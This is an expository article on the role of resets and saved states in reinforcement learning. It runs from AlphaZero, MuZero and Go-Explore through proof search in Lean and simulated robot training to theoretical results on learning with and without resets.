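AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move and played 4.9 million games over three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move and played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero's chess training lasted only nine hours because 5,000 of Google's processors generated games in parallel. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in the final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters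 chess, shogi, and Go*, that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

To test how well the network could play without branches, Silver and colleagues took a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, and had it choose the network's most probable move. The network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With search, it rated 5,185. Even without search, its rating was nearly as high as the 3,144 that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, achieved with search in the same tournament. Training on the results of branches had therefore produced a skill that worked without them, although much of the program's strength still came from searching during play.

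### Branches inside a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removed this requirement. It turns its recent observations into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A learned model takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another part of the network predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that it follows each branch using the model's predictions instead of the game's rules.

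The trainer feeds the model the actions that MuZero took over five steps of recorded play and trains it to match its predicted rewards to the real ones, its values to the later results, and its move probabilities to the visit shares from the searches. The hidden state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can leave out anything irrelevant to these predictions.

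MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, again with 800 simulations per search. In Go, its model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as those in training. In Atari games, where it used 50 simulations, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate for Atari than for Go. They also found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy alone, and took this as a sign that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

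They also trained a version with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience without searching. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. However, this version had no search during play either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of search as a source of training data. Another experiment varied only the amount of search during training. Six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough to learn an effective policy, and more simulations gave much higher scores.

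MuZero's search needs no saved states, so a learner with a good enough model could branch from a situation it will never meet again, even long afterwards. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze uses its latest network to search again from old positions in recorded play, which gives it new training targets without new experience. After 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 38 days of play, its median score across 57 games was 731% on a scale where 100% is the level of a human tester. The best earlier method with the same amount of experience scored 431%. The standard MuZero reached 2,041%, but used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play.

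### Returning before exploring

Searching from the current state helps little when the program can't reach any state worth searching from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to perform a long series of precise actions before scoring any points, so random play almost never earns a reward. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes earlier programs' poor results on such games to two failures.

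In *detachment*, the learner loses track of a promising place. For example, a learner that earns a bonus for visiting new places might explore half of one corridor and then switch to another. By the time it finishes there, the explored half of the first corridor no longer earns a bonus, and its policy may no longer be able to reach the unexplored half.

The other is *derailment*, in which the learner's own random exploration keeps it from getting back to a promising place. Suppose the way there takes 100 exact actions, and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random action that is always fatal. The learner will get there about once in 170 attempts.

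Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of situations it has visited, grouped into *cells*. To assign a situation to a cell, the simplest version shrinks the screen image to a few pixels and a few shades of grey, so that similar screens fall together. The program then repeats one cycle:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It restores the emulator to the saved state for that cell.
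3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to an old cell, it replaces the stored one.

The archive prevents detachment because places stay in it once they are listed. Restoring a saved state prevents derailment because the program returns without taking any actions that could go wrong. This phase found action sequences that scored higher than the average human in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. The first version of the method, in *Go-Explore* (2019), already followed this cycle and had a second phase to turn the sequences into a usable policy.

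### Memorising a deterministic game

The second phase is necessary because a sequence of button presses is not yet a policy. In the original version of the Atari test environment, however, replaying such a sequence always gave the same score, because every game began in the same state and contained no randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how well a program could score by exploiting this.

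The Brute is a program that treats the entire history of actions and screens since the start of the game as its state. It treats situations with different histories as unrelated, however similar they look. It stores every history it has tried in a tree and works backwards from the scores to find the best action at each point. It needs to try each action only once at each point, because a second try would give the same result. The Brute then follows the best sequence it has found, occasionally taking a random action in case there is a better one. It doesn't need saved states, because it can return to any state it has visited by replaying the same actions from the start.

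To defeat such programs, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*, where the emulator has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a plan has 20 changes of action, all 20 happen on time about once in 300 attempts. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames. The comparison program is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to choose its actions from the last few screens.

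| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed in every game, while DQN's hardly changed. When an action comes late, DQN responds to the slightly different screen, but the Brute may never have tried the resulting history.

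Varying only the start of the game doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers had started each test after a random number of idle steps or from a position in a person's game. Everything after the start was still deterministic, so a program like the Brute could memorise one sequence for each starting point. Replacing some actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but it can also ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, a player loses a life by jumping off the pyramid just once. With sticky actions, the player can usually cancel a wrong jump in time by releasing the controls.

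The Brute's ability depends entirely on exact repetition, and no learner with a single life could acquire it. But the ability hardly carries over to other circumstances. The Brute can play a game well in one way from one starting state, and a slightly late button press is enough to make it fail.

### Turning sequences into policies

Go-Explore's first phase produces sequences with the same weakness. In the second phase, *robustification*, Ecoffet and colleagues turn on sticky actions and train a policy with the *backward algorithm*. The learner starts from a saved state near the end of a successful sequence and practises until it does about as well as the sequence did. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the learner starts from the beginning of the game. The sticky actions keep pushing the learner off the recorded route, so it has to learn how to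 continue from nearby states.

The resulting policy can score higher or lower than the sequences it learned from. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first phase's best sequences averaged 24,758 points and the final policies averaged 43,791. In Gravitar, another Atari game, the average fell from 13,385 for the sequences to 7,588 for the policies.

| Player or program | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
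| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier program tested with sticky actions | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, designed cells, returning by a learned policy | 97,728 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore, designed cells, returning by saved states | 1,731,645 |

Ecoffet and colleagues defined the designed cells by what matters in the game: the level, the room, the player's position and the keys collected. These cells raised the score of the version with saved states about 40-fold. The highest score therefore reflects human knowledge of the game as well as the ability to return to saved states.

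An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows more clearly what returning to saved states contributes. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only if it succeeded. Ordinary PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a program that earned bonuses for reaching new cells. Go-Explore's first phase succeeded with a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies trained from its sequences worked in 99% of trials. The bonus program used the same cells as Go-Explore, so a better description of the task can't explain why only Go-Explore succeeded.

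Go-Explore can also explore without saved states. In the *policy-based* version, the learner trains a policy that takes a destination as an input, and uses it to return to the chosen cell along the best known route. Each return takes time and may fail, but the policy learns with randomness from the start, so it needs no separate robustification. The policy can also help with exploration, because once it has learned to cross an obstacle, it can cross similar ones without rediscovering how through random actions. It eventually found over four times as many new cells as random actions did.

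With designed cells, this version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, about an eighteenth of the score with saved states. On Pitfall, a similarly difficult game, it scored 20,093, about a fifth of the score with saved states. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. In both games it still beat the average human and every earlier program. Much of the benefit thus comes from remembering a promising place and returning to it before exploring. This requires a way back to that place, but not an exact copy of the earlier state, and these learners could start over whenever a game ended.

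### Choosing where to restart

Go-Explore chooses cells by rules that its designers adapted to Atari. Yin and colleagues tested a simpler use of saved states that works with ordinary learning methods. Some episodes begin at the usual start. For the others, the program takes a batch of visited states, estimates the learner's uncertainty about each, and starts from the one with the highest uncertainty. One measure of uncertainty is how rarely the learner has encountered similar screens.

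A small test called Deep Sea shows why restarting from saved states helps. The learner moves down a grid of 50 rows, going left or right at each step, and earns its main reward only if it goes right all 50 times. Random play succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts on average, or about once in a million billion. A learner that can restart from the furthest point it has reached needs only one more correct move to get further. Three of the four learners that Yin and colleagues tried earned almost nothing in 300,000 steps without saved states, and all four did much better with them.

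With saved states, an otherwise ordinary deep Q-learning method scored above the human average in Montezuma's Revenge. Its policy reached about 7,100 points, but the best game during training reached 14,300, which suggests that the policy had not learned everything found during exploration. Yin and colleagues also tried restarting from randomly chosen visited states, which worked much less well than choosing uncertain ones. This agrees with the results for language models, where random branch points helped little.

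The benefit of saved states largely disappeared when rewards were frequent. In an easy version of a task where a pole must be swung up and balanced, two of three methods learned about equally fast with and without saved states. In Pitfall, the method failed to score even with saved states. Yin and colleagues suspect it failed because one screen doesn't show everything that matters in the game, a problem that returning to a saved state doesn't solve.

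Starting every episode from a saved state also worked badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Yin and colleagues think the learner forgot how to play the opening because it stopped collecting experience there. Starting 10% to 30% of episodes from the beginning of the game avoided the problem.

### Proofs from search

Recent work applies tree search to mathematical proof, where states are as easy to save as in chess. In Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, the state is the set of statements still to prove. An action, called a *tactic*, is a command that transforms one of these statements. Lean runs each tactic or rejects it, and a program can always return to an earlier state and try another.

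*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces reinforcement learning in Lean to Polu and colleagues, who used *expert iteration*. The program searches for proofs, trains its network on those it finds, and searches again with the improved network. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines this kind of learning with a search adapted from AlphaZero. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a separate program for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

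In proof search, a tactic can split a statement into several parts that must all be proved, whereas a chess player needs only one good move at each turn. Proof by induction, for example, requires a base case and a step from each number to the next. AlphaProof adds an *AND node* to the search tree to represent such a split. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search works first on the part with the worst value estimate, because the hardest part determines how long the whole proof will take.

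*NanoProof* (2026), an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search, defines the reward as minus the depth of the finished proof tree. If the base case has depth two and the induction step has depth nine, the whole proof has depth ten, counting the tactic that split it, so a shorter base case wouldn't improve the score.

AlphaZero must commit to a move, then search again after its opponent replies. *NanoProof* runs one search per theorem, and the path it finds is the proof. Like the Brute's button presses, the proof is a fixed sequence that might fail if anything changed. But Lean checks proofs deterministically, so a proof that works once will keep working. Only the network has to work on new theorems, and it improves by training on what the searches find.

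AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that it had formulated itself, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). It could also keep training on variants of a hard problem while trying to solve it. Its Olympiad result took several days of computation, whereas human contestants get nine hours.

*REAP* (2026) applies the same approach to a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. The model learned first from existing proofs, then from the results of its own searches. It solved 79.9% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem and a separate program to pick out relevant theorems. This figure includes search at test time, so it doesn't measure what the network could prove alone. However, records of the searches suggest that training shifted the model towards tactics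 that make substantial progress, such as establishing a useful intermediate result, and away from repeated small adjustments.

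## Robots trained in thousands of simulated copies

Nobody can undo a real robot's fall by loading a saved file, as they could with a game or a proof. Most robots that learn to walk by trial and error train in a physics simulator, where a reset is instant and breaks nothing. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) explains that most work on robots trains in simulation before moving to hardware because harder tasks need more data. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged Minitaur to walk directly on the real robot, but they warn that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot.

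### One training run, step by step

Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles while following commands for speed and direction. The policy receives the robot's velocity, tilt, joint positions and joint speeds, its own last action, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. Fifty times a second, it outputs a target position for each joint, which a simple controller turns into a motor torque. Training repeats this cycle 1,500 times:

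1. *Act.* All 4,096 simulated copies of the robot follow the same policy for 24 steps, or about half a second. They earn reward mainly for matching the commanded speed and direction, and lose some for collisions and jerky movement.
2. *Reset.* If a copy's main body hits the ground, the simulator puts it back on its feet at the centre of a square of terrain and gives it a new command. It does the same after 20 seconds, even if the copy is still walking.
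3. *Update.* The trainer combines the 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 steps and uses them to update the one policy that every copy shares.

The whole run took less than 20 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).

The trainer uses PPO, so an action gets credit if it turns out better than the critic predicted. After each update, the copies continue from their current states, so one 20-second walk spans about 42 versions of the policy. Unlike GRPO, which compares several answers to one prompt, the trainer never compares several continuations of one state. Resets let a copy start again after a fall, and the policy learns from the combined experience of all the copies.

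The 20-second limit can end an attempt even when the robot is walking well. The critic, which estimates future reward, can predict a fall from the robot's posture, but its inputs don't include the time remaining. If training treated the time limit as the end of all reward, good walking would sometimes appear to cause a sudden loss of reward. When time runs out, Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have received by continuing, so the policy is trained as if the walk had no time limit. This raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

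The simulator also adjusts the terrain to each copy's ability. Steps are 5 to 20 centimetres high, and slopes range from flat to 25 degrees. A copy that walks off the edge of its 8-metre square starts its next episode on harder terrain, while one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves to easier terrain. Copies that pass the hardest level go to a random level, so the policy doesn't forget what it learned earlier. After 500 updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs. After 1,000, they had reached the hardest level of every type of terrain.

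Many copies also make the data more varied. When Rudin and colleagues used fewer robots but kept the total number of steps per update constant, performance slowly declined. They attribute this to repetition, since one robot's successive steps are much alike. With too many robots, each contributed too short a stretch of movement to learn from, and performance dropped sharply. A learner with one body gets only closely related steps, although it can store them and mix old experience with new.

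### Four centuries of practice in a week

The ANYmal run took 98,304 × 1,500, or about 147 million, steps. At 50 steps per second, that is 34 days of robot time. More recent runs can be far larger. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, to imitate recorded human movements. They used 128 GPUs for seven days. Their published settings give the total experience:

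- 128 GPUs × 4,096 copies per GPU = 524,288 copies
- 524,288 copies × 24 steps × 50,000 updates ≈ 629 billion steps
- 629 billion steps ÷ 50 steps per second ≈ 12.6 billion seconds, or 399 years

The 399 years is the total for all the copies combined. Each copy took 24 × 50,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of movement. The run lasted a week, so each copy accumulated movement about 25 times more slowly than a real robot would. The ANYmal copies each moved for 12 minutes in a run of just under 20 minutes. In both cases, the advantage over a real robot comes entirely from the number of copies.

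An older project used even more experience. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI taught a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of the cube, while ordinary software calculated which turns to make. Training took several months on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten training in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They used one GPU to train the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk over rough ground. Standard PPO discards its data after each update, but their methods store old steps and reuse them. The simulation still runs thousands of copies of the robot. An episode ends when anything but a foot touches the ground.

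### Starting partway through a movement

A recorded movement gives the trainer useful states from which to start attempts. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to imitate movements such as running, dancing and backflips. If every attempt at a backflip starts from standing, the character has little reason to jump, because until it can land, it falls and scores worse than if it had stayed on the ground. It also can't discover that a full turn in the air earns a high reward until it has completed one.

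Peng and colleagues instead start each episode at a random moment in the recording. Some episodes begin upside down in mid-air and others just before touchdown, so the character can practise landing before it can jump. They found that this method, which they call *reference state initialization*, and ending the episode at a fall were both critical for highly dynamic skills. Even so, the backflip, which lasts 1.75 seconds, took 72 million steps to learn, or about 28 days of practice at 30 steps per second.

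Ending the episode at a fall keeps the early data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor, but it also means a policy trained to do backflips never practises getting up. Peng and colleagues trained getting up as a separate skill, with one reference movement for rising from face down and another for rising from face up.

Reference starts require more than saved-state access, because the learner has not yet reached these states itself. The designer supplies useful starting states taken from someone who can already perform the movement. Nobody could hold a real robot upside down in the air and release it at the right speed of rotation, but a robot can benefit from such starts in simulation. Seo and colleagues trained the G1 on randomly chosen segments of recorded movements, and the physical robot then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

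Luo and colleagues choose segments partly by how often the policy fails on them, so that it practises difficult movements more. Their 399 years of practice are enough to go through all 611 hours of recordings about 5,700 times. But the policy also succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation on 7,016 clips of kinds of movement that were absent from training. The recordings came from people, who had no resets when they learned to move.

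### Facts the robot can't sense

A simulator has the exact position and speed of every part of the robot, including many values that a real robot can't measure. Trainers can give this *privileged information* to the critic, since the robot doesn't need a critic after training. Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy noisy estimates of where the fingertips and the cube were. Their critic also received the exact values, along with the position and velocity of everything else in the simulation. Luo and colleagues gave their critic the robot's true speed and the position of each part of its body. The extra information can help the critic judge actions more accurately, and since only the critic receives it, the policy doesn't learn to depend on values that a real robot won't have.

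The trainer can also use privileged information, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground, to train a teacher policy. A student policy, which receives only what the robot's sensors would report, then learns to choose the same actions. To do so, it has to use clues in its recent readings, such as a foot that slid further than expected. Rudin and colleagues credit a teacher-student method by Miki and colleagues with outstanding robustness, even when the robot's map of the terrain was poor.

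Akkaya and colleagues used a teacher for a different purpose, to transfer a skill to a redesigned network without repeating months of training. The student chose the actions in the simulation, and training moved its action probabilities towards the teacher's. This lets a student learn what the teacher would do in situations caused by the student's own mistakes.

A privileged critic and a privileged teacher both require a trainer with a complete record of the state. That record also makes exact resets possible, though neither method needs resets.

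### Making the copies differ

If every simulated robot were identical, the policy might work only for that robot. *Domain randomization* varies the simulated physics so that the real robot is more likely to resemble something in training. Rudin and colleagues varied the ground's friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25 across copies, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every 10 seconds. Luo and colleagues used static friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6 and moved the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres in some directions. Seo and colleagues also varied the robot's mass, the settings of its joint controllers and the delay before an action takes effect.

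Two copies in the same posture are then in different states, because friction and delay affect what happens next. The policy can't sense these properties directly, so identical readings may call for different actions. Suppose a long stride earns 10 points on a floor with good grip and none on a slippery floor, while a short stride earns 7 on either. A policy trained only on good floors learns the long stride. If half the floors are slippery, the long stride averages 5 points, so the policy learns the short one. A policy that could tell the floors apart would average 8.5.

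Recent experience can help it do so. Luo and colleagues' policy receives the last ten steps of sensor readings, which cover a fifth of a second. The network Akkaya and colleagues trained has a memory that can carry information for longer.

It is hard to know how much to vary each property. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice, starting from a single simulation calibrated to the real hand. Their algorithm repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The algorithm widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly.

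They tested this on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes per trial over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
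| Automatic ranges, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| The same run, after 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| The same run, after 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, best of the longer and larger runs | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After 14 days, the two methods did about equally well in simulation, but the policy with automatic ranges had about five times as many successes on the real hand. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference is much larger than the reported errors.

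Randomization mattered even more for the separate network that located the cube in camera images. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about the same as random guessing. Training on randomized images changed the errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Domain randomization makes training more like a varied life. Unlike the Brute, which memorises button presses, a walking policy learns from many slightly different bodies and floors, much as a toddler has to cope with carpet, tiles and new shoes. However, the simulated robots meet these conditions at the same time, so each update averages over slippery floors and floors with good grip, whereas a toddler may spend weeks on carpet before first stepping onto ice.

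The variation is also limited to what the designers thought to include. Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover effects they had not modelled by letting randomly generated networks disturb the simulation, but these could act only in ways the simulator allowed. A fall in simulation also only lowers the robot's reward. Because the copies vary, exact repetition is unlikely to explain any ability that a toddler has and a robot trained this way lacks. The absence of lasting consequences is a more plausible explanation.

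### Where transfer fails

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real worlds, from the *performance gap*, the difference in a policy's average total reward between the two. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even if the simulation is inaccurate. But a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and then fail on a real robot.

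For body movements that avoid complicated contact, the gap between simulated and real performance can now be small. Luo and colleagues tried 124 movements once each on the real G1, which completed 123, compared with all 124 in simulation. The average error in the position of its body parts rose only from 22.3 to 25.7 millimetres. The error barely changed in the upper body but rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres at the feet. The test left out stair climbing and sitting because the training data excluded them, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic movements.

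Errors are likely at the feet, which press against the ground, because simulators model contact poorly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform and friction changes with speed, but simulators often use single points of contact and simple springs to save computation. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), current simulators also only partly capture motor delays and play in the gears, so a simulated movement can look right but be physically wrong.

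Contact is harder to simulate for hands than for feet, because a hand may touch an object in many places at once. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simplified contact simulation keeps policies from learning to use touch well, which is essential for turning an object within the fingers.

Some failures depend on the robot's past. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a battery's voltage varies with load, temperature and age, and that the available motor torque falls with it. Joints also wear and warm up. Simulators rarely include these effects, so each reset normally returns a simulated robot to an unworn state. Changes to a real robot can also make a policy perform worse. When Akkaya and colleagues tested an earlier block-turning policy on their modified hand, it averaged 4.0 successes, down from 18.8 in the original tests. They presume that changes to the equipment caused the drop.

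### Learning after deployment

The policy stayed fixed on the real ANYmal, so the robot did not learn from the problems it had there. It could climb and descend stairs, but errors in the ground map it built with a laser scanner made it less reliable than in simulation. Rudin and colleagues therefore limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

Engineers do learn from such failures. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which they train a policy, try it on hardware, find where the simulator is inaccurate, correct it and train again. A 15-minute training run is useful largely because they may need to repeat this cycle many times. Real experience therefore affects the policy only after someone has diagnosed the problem and built the solution into the simulator.

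A policy with memory can also adjust without changing its weights. Akkaya and colleagues report signs that their policy does this while handling an object. They suggest that the simulated environments were too varied for the network to memorise a separate solution for each, so it learned to adapt to whichever one it was in. These adjustments last only as long as the memory keeps its contents.

Experience on the G1 can also train a separate model. Luo and colleagues had people steer the robot through tasks using virtual-reality equipment, then trained a model on about 1,000 recordings of these sessions to send commands to the controller. In six of ten trials, the robot picked up a drink can, walked to a bin, opened the lid with its foot and threw the can in. The model learns from the operators' actions rather than from the robot's own trial and error.

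Some researchers continue training the policy on hardware. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) and *SHOES* (2026), both about the gap between simulated training and real robots, cite *Robot Trains Robot*, a project that adapts humanoid policies in the real world.

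## What is lost when resets are removed: theory and experiments

A robot that learns outside a simulator can't undo a mistake or return to a state to see what else might have happened there. Being unable to return matters even when nothing can go wrong, because a learner may need several samples from one state to judge it correctly.

### Judging a state from one visit

Many methods update their estimate of a state's value before the attempt ends. They compare the current estimate with any reward received on the way to the next state plus that state's estimated value. This suits a single life, which may never end.

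Suppose state A leads with equal probability to state B, worth 0, or state C, worth 10, so A is worth 5. A learner that already estimates A's value as 5 has an error of −5 when it goes on to B and +5 when it goes on to C. The squared error is 25 either way, so it averages 25 over many visits even though the estimate is right. This error comes entirely from the randomness of what follows A.

Multiplying the errors from two independent samples from A gives the right answer on average. Half the time both samples lead to the same state and the product is +25, and half the time they lead to different states and the product is −25, so the average is 0. If the estimate were 7 instead, each error would be −7 or +3, and the product would average 4, the square of the true error of 2. The squared error from a single sample would average 29.

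The *double-sampling problem* is that an unbiased estimate of the squared error requires two independent samples from the same state and action, but a learner learning from an unbroken stream of experience gets only one before it moves on.

If only A's value could change, the extra 25 would do no harm, since 5 would still give the lowest squared error. But the learner also estimates the values of B and C from the rewards of 0 and 10 that follow them. With the correct values, the total squared error on one pass is 25, all from A. If the learner instead values B at 2.5 and C at 7.5, the total is 12.5, with 6.25 from A and 6.25 from B or C. Minimising the squared error therefore leads to wrong values for B and C, because moving them closer together reduces the error at A by more than it adds at B or C.

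Most practical methods hold the next state's value fixed while they update the current one. This removes the incentive to distort B and C, but makes it harder to prove that the estimates will settle on the right values. The problem doesn't arise when an action always has the same result. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so a language model's trainer would learn nothing new from a second sample.

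### What saved states make learnable

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin built a learning method around repeated samples in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SimGolf, starts with a set of candidate value functions, such as those a particular neural network can represent. It then repeats one cycle:

1. It picks the remaining candidate that promises the highest total reward.
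2. It plays one episode, always taking the action that this candidate rates highest.
3. It returns to each state it visited and repeats the action it took there many times, to sample what follows.
4. It discards candidates whose values disagree too much with the averages of those samples.

The most promising candidate's policy is good if the candidate is right, and following that policy produces evidence against the candidate if it is wrong. Averaging many samples removes most of the false error. In the example, comparing A's value with the average of 100 samples would reduce the false squared error from 25 to 0.25.

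The proof that SimGolf works needs two assumptions. The first, *realizability*, is that one of the candidates gives the correct value of every action under the best possible policy. The second, *coverability*, limits how many different places policies can lead to. It requires a distribution over states and actions such that no policy reaches any state-action pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to it. The learner doesn't have to know this distribution. If a game has millions of possible screens but only 50 underlying situations, each with four actions, C is at most 200.

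Earlier methods that lacked saved states needed a much stronger assumption than realizability, called *Bellman completeness*. It requires that using any candidate in the set, even a wrong one, to calculate values by looking one step ahead produces a function that is also in the set. Adding a candidate can break this condition, because the function calculated from it may not be in the set.

The weaker assumption makes a new class of problems learnable. One example is a robot learning to tidy a room where a television is on. The picture fills much of the camera's view and changes over time, but the robot's actions don't affect it and it is irrelevant to the task. Mhammedi and colleagues gave the first proof that a learner can solve such problems in their general form, provided that each observation contains enough information to identify the part of the situation that matters. Earlier methods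 required either that this part change deterministically or that the observation divide into separate pieces.

SimGolf remains theoretical because nobody knows how to do its first step efficiently for a large set of candidates. Another method, RVFS, needs far less computation but stronger assumptions. It lists the states and actions where its value estimates have failed a test, and returns to them to improve the estimates. This list is similar to Go-Explore's archive. The guarantee for RVFS is very loose. Halving the permitted shortfall in reward multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 8,000, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by about 8 million.

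Both methods can produce a policy that runs without the simulator. SimGolf's policy chooses actions from the current state alone. RVFS first finds a policy that has to sample the results of each action before choosing one, then trains another policy to imitate it.

These results show that saved states are sufficient under the stated assumptions, but not that they are necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that realizability and coverability are too weak for a learner that must restart from the beginning, by analogy with learning from a fixed set of recordings, where similar assumptions are known to be too weak. They also cite a result by Li and colleagues for a narrower case, in which saved states allow guarantees that are impossible without them. In that case, the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, and the best action is better than the rest by a clear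 margin.

Even in that separation, both learners can start again. It measures the benefit of returning to the middle of an episode, so it doesn't capture everything a learner loses by having a single life.

### Two doors

A simple example shows part of what is lost without resets. Suppose a learner faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a room where it earns a point each day, and the other leads to an empty room and locks permanently once the learner enters. If a reset returns the learner to the doors every morning, it loses one point by choosing wrong on the first day and takes the other door from then on. If it has a single life of 1,000 days with no resets, it loses all 1,000 points by choosing wrong.

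No learning method can do better than a coin toss here, because the learner has no evidence until it is too late to use it. The expected loss is 500 points over 1,000 days and 5,000 points over 10,000, so the average loss per day stays at half a point. This rules out the usual kind of guarantee in learning theory, that the average loss will approach zero as experience grows.

Guarantees for a single life therefore have to assume that mistakes can be undone or that help is available. If the locked door reopened after ten days, the learner would lose at most ten points, however long it lived. Help could come from someone who unlocks the door or marks it beforehand. Earlier lives can also provide a warning, if something carries it over to the next life.

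*Leave no Trace* cites Moldovan and Abbeel's formal definition of a safe action as one after which the learner can still reach every other state. The single-life framework of Chen and colleagues assumes that success is the only inescapable state, which rules out traps. Few real situations meet such conditions exactly. For instance, a dropped glass stays broken, though this rarely stops the person who dropped it from learning other things.

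### Learning the way back

One response to missing resets is to have the learner perform them itself. *Leave no Trace* trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning to a normal starting state. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks the reset policy's estimated value for the proposed action. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. When the value is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so the forward policy can explore further.

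In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation where an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In a simulation of a robot running near a cliff, the method used about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and achieved a higher final reward. Under ordinary training, the robot wasted much of its time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting for a reset.

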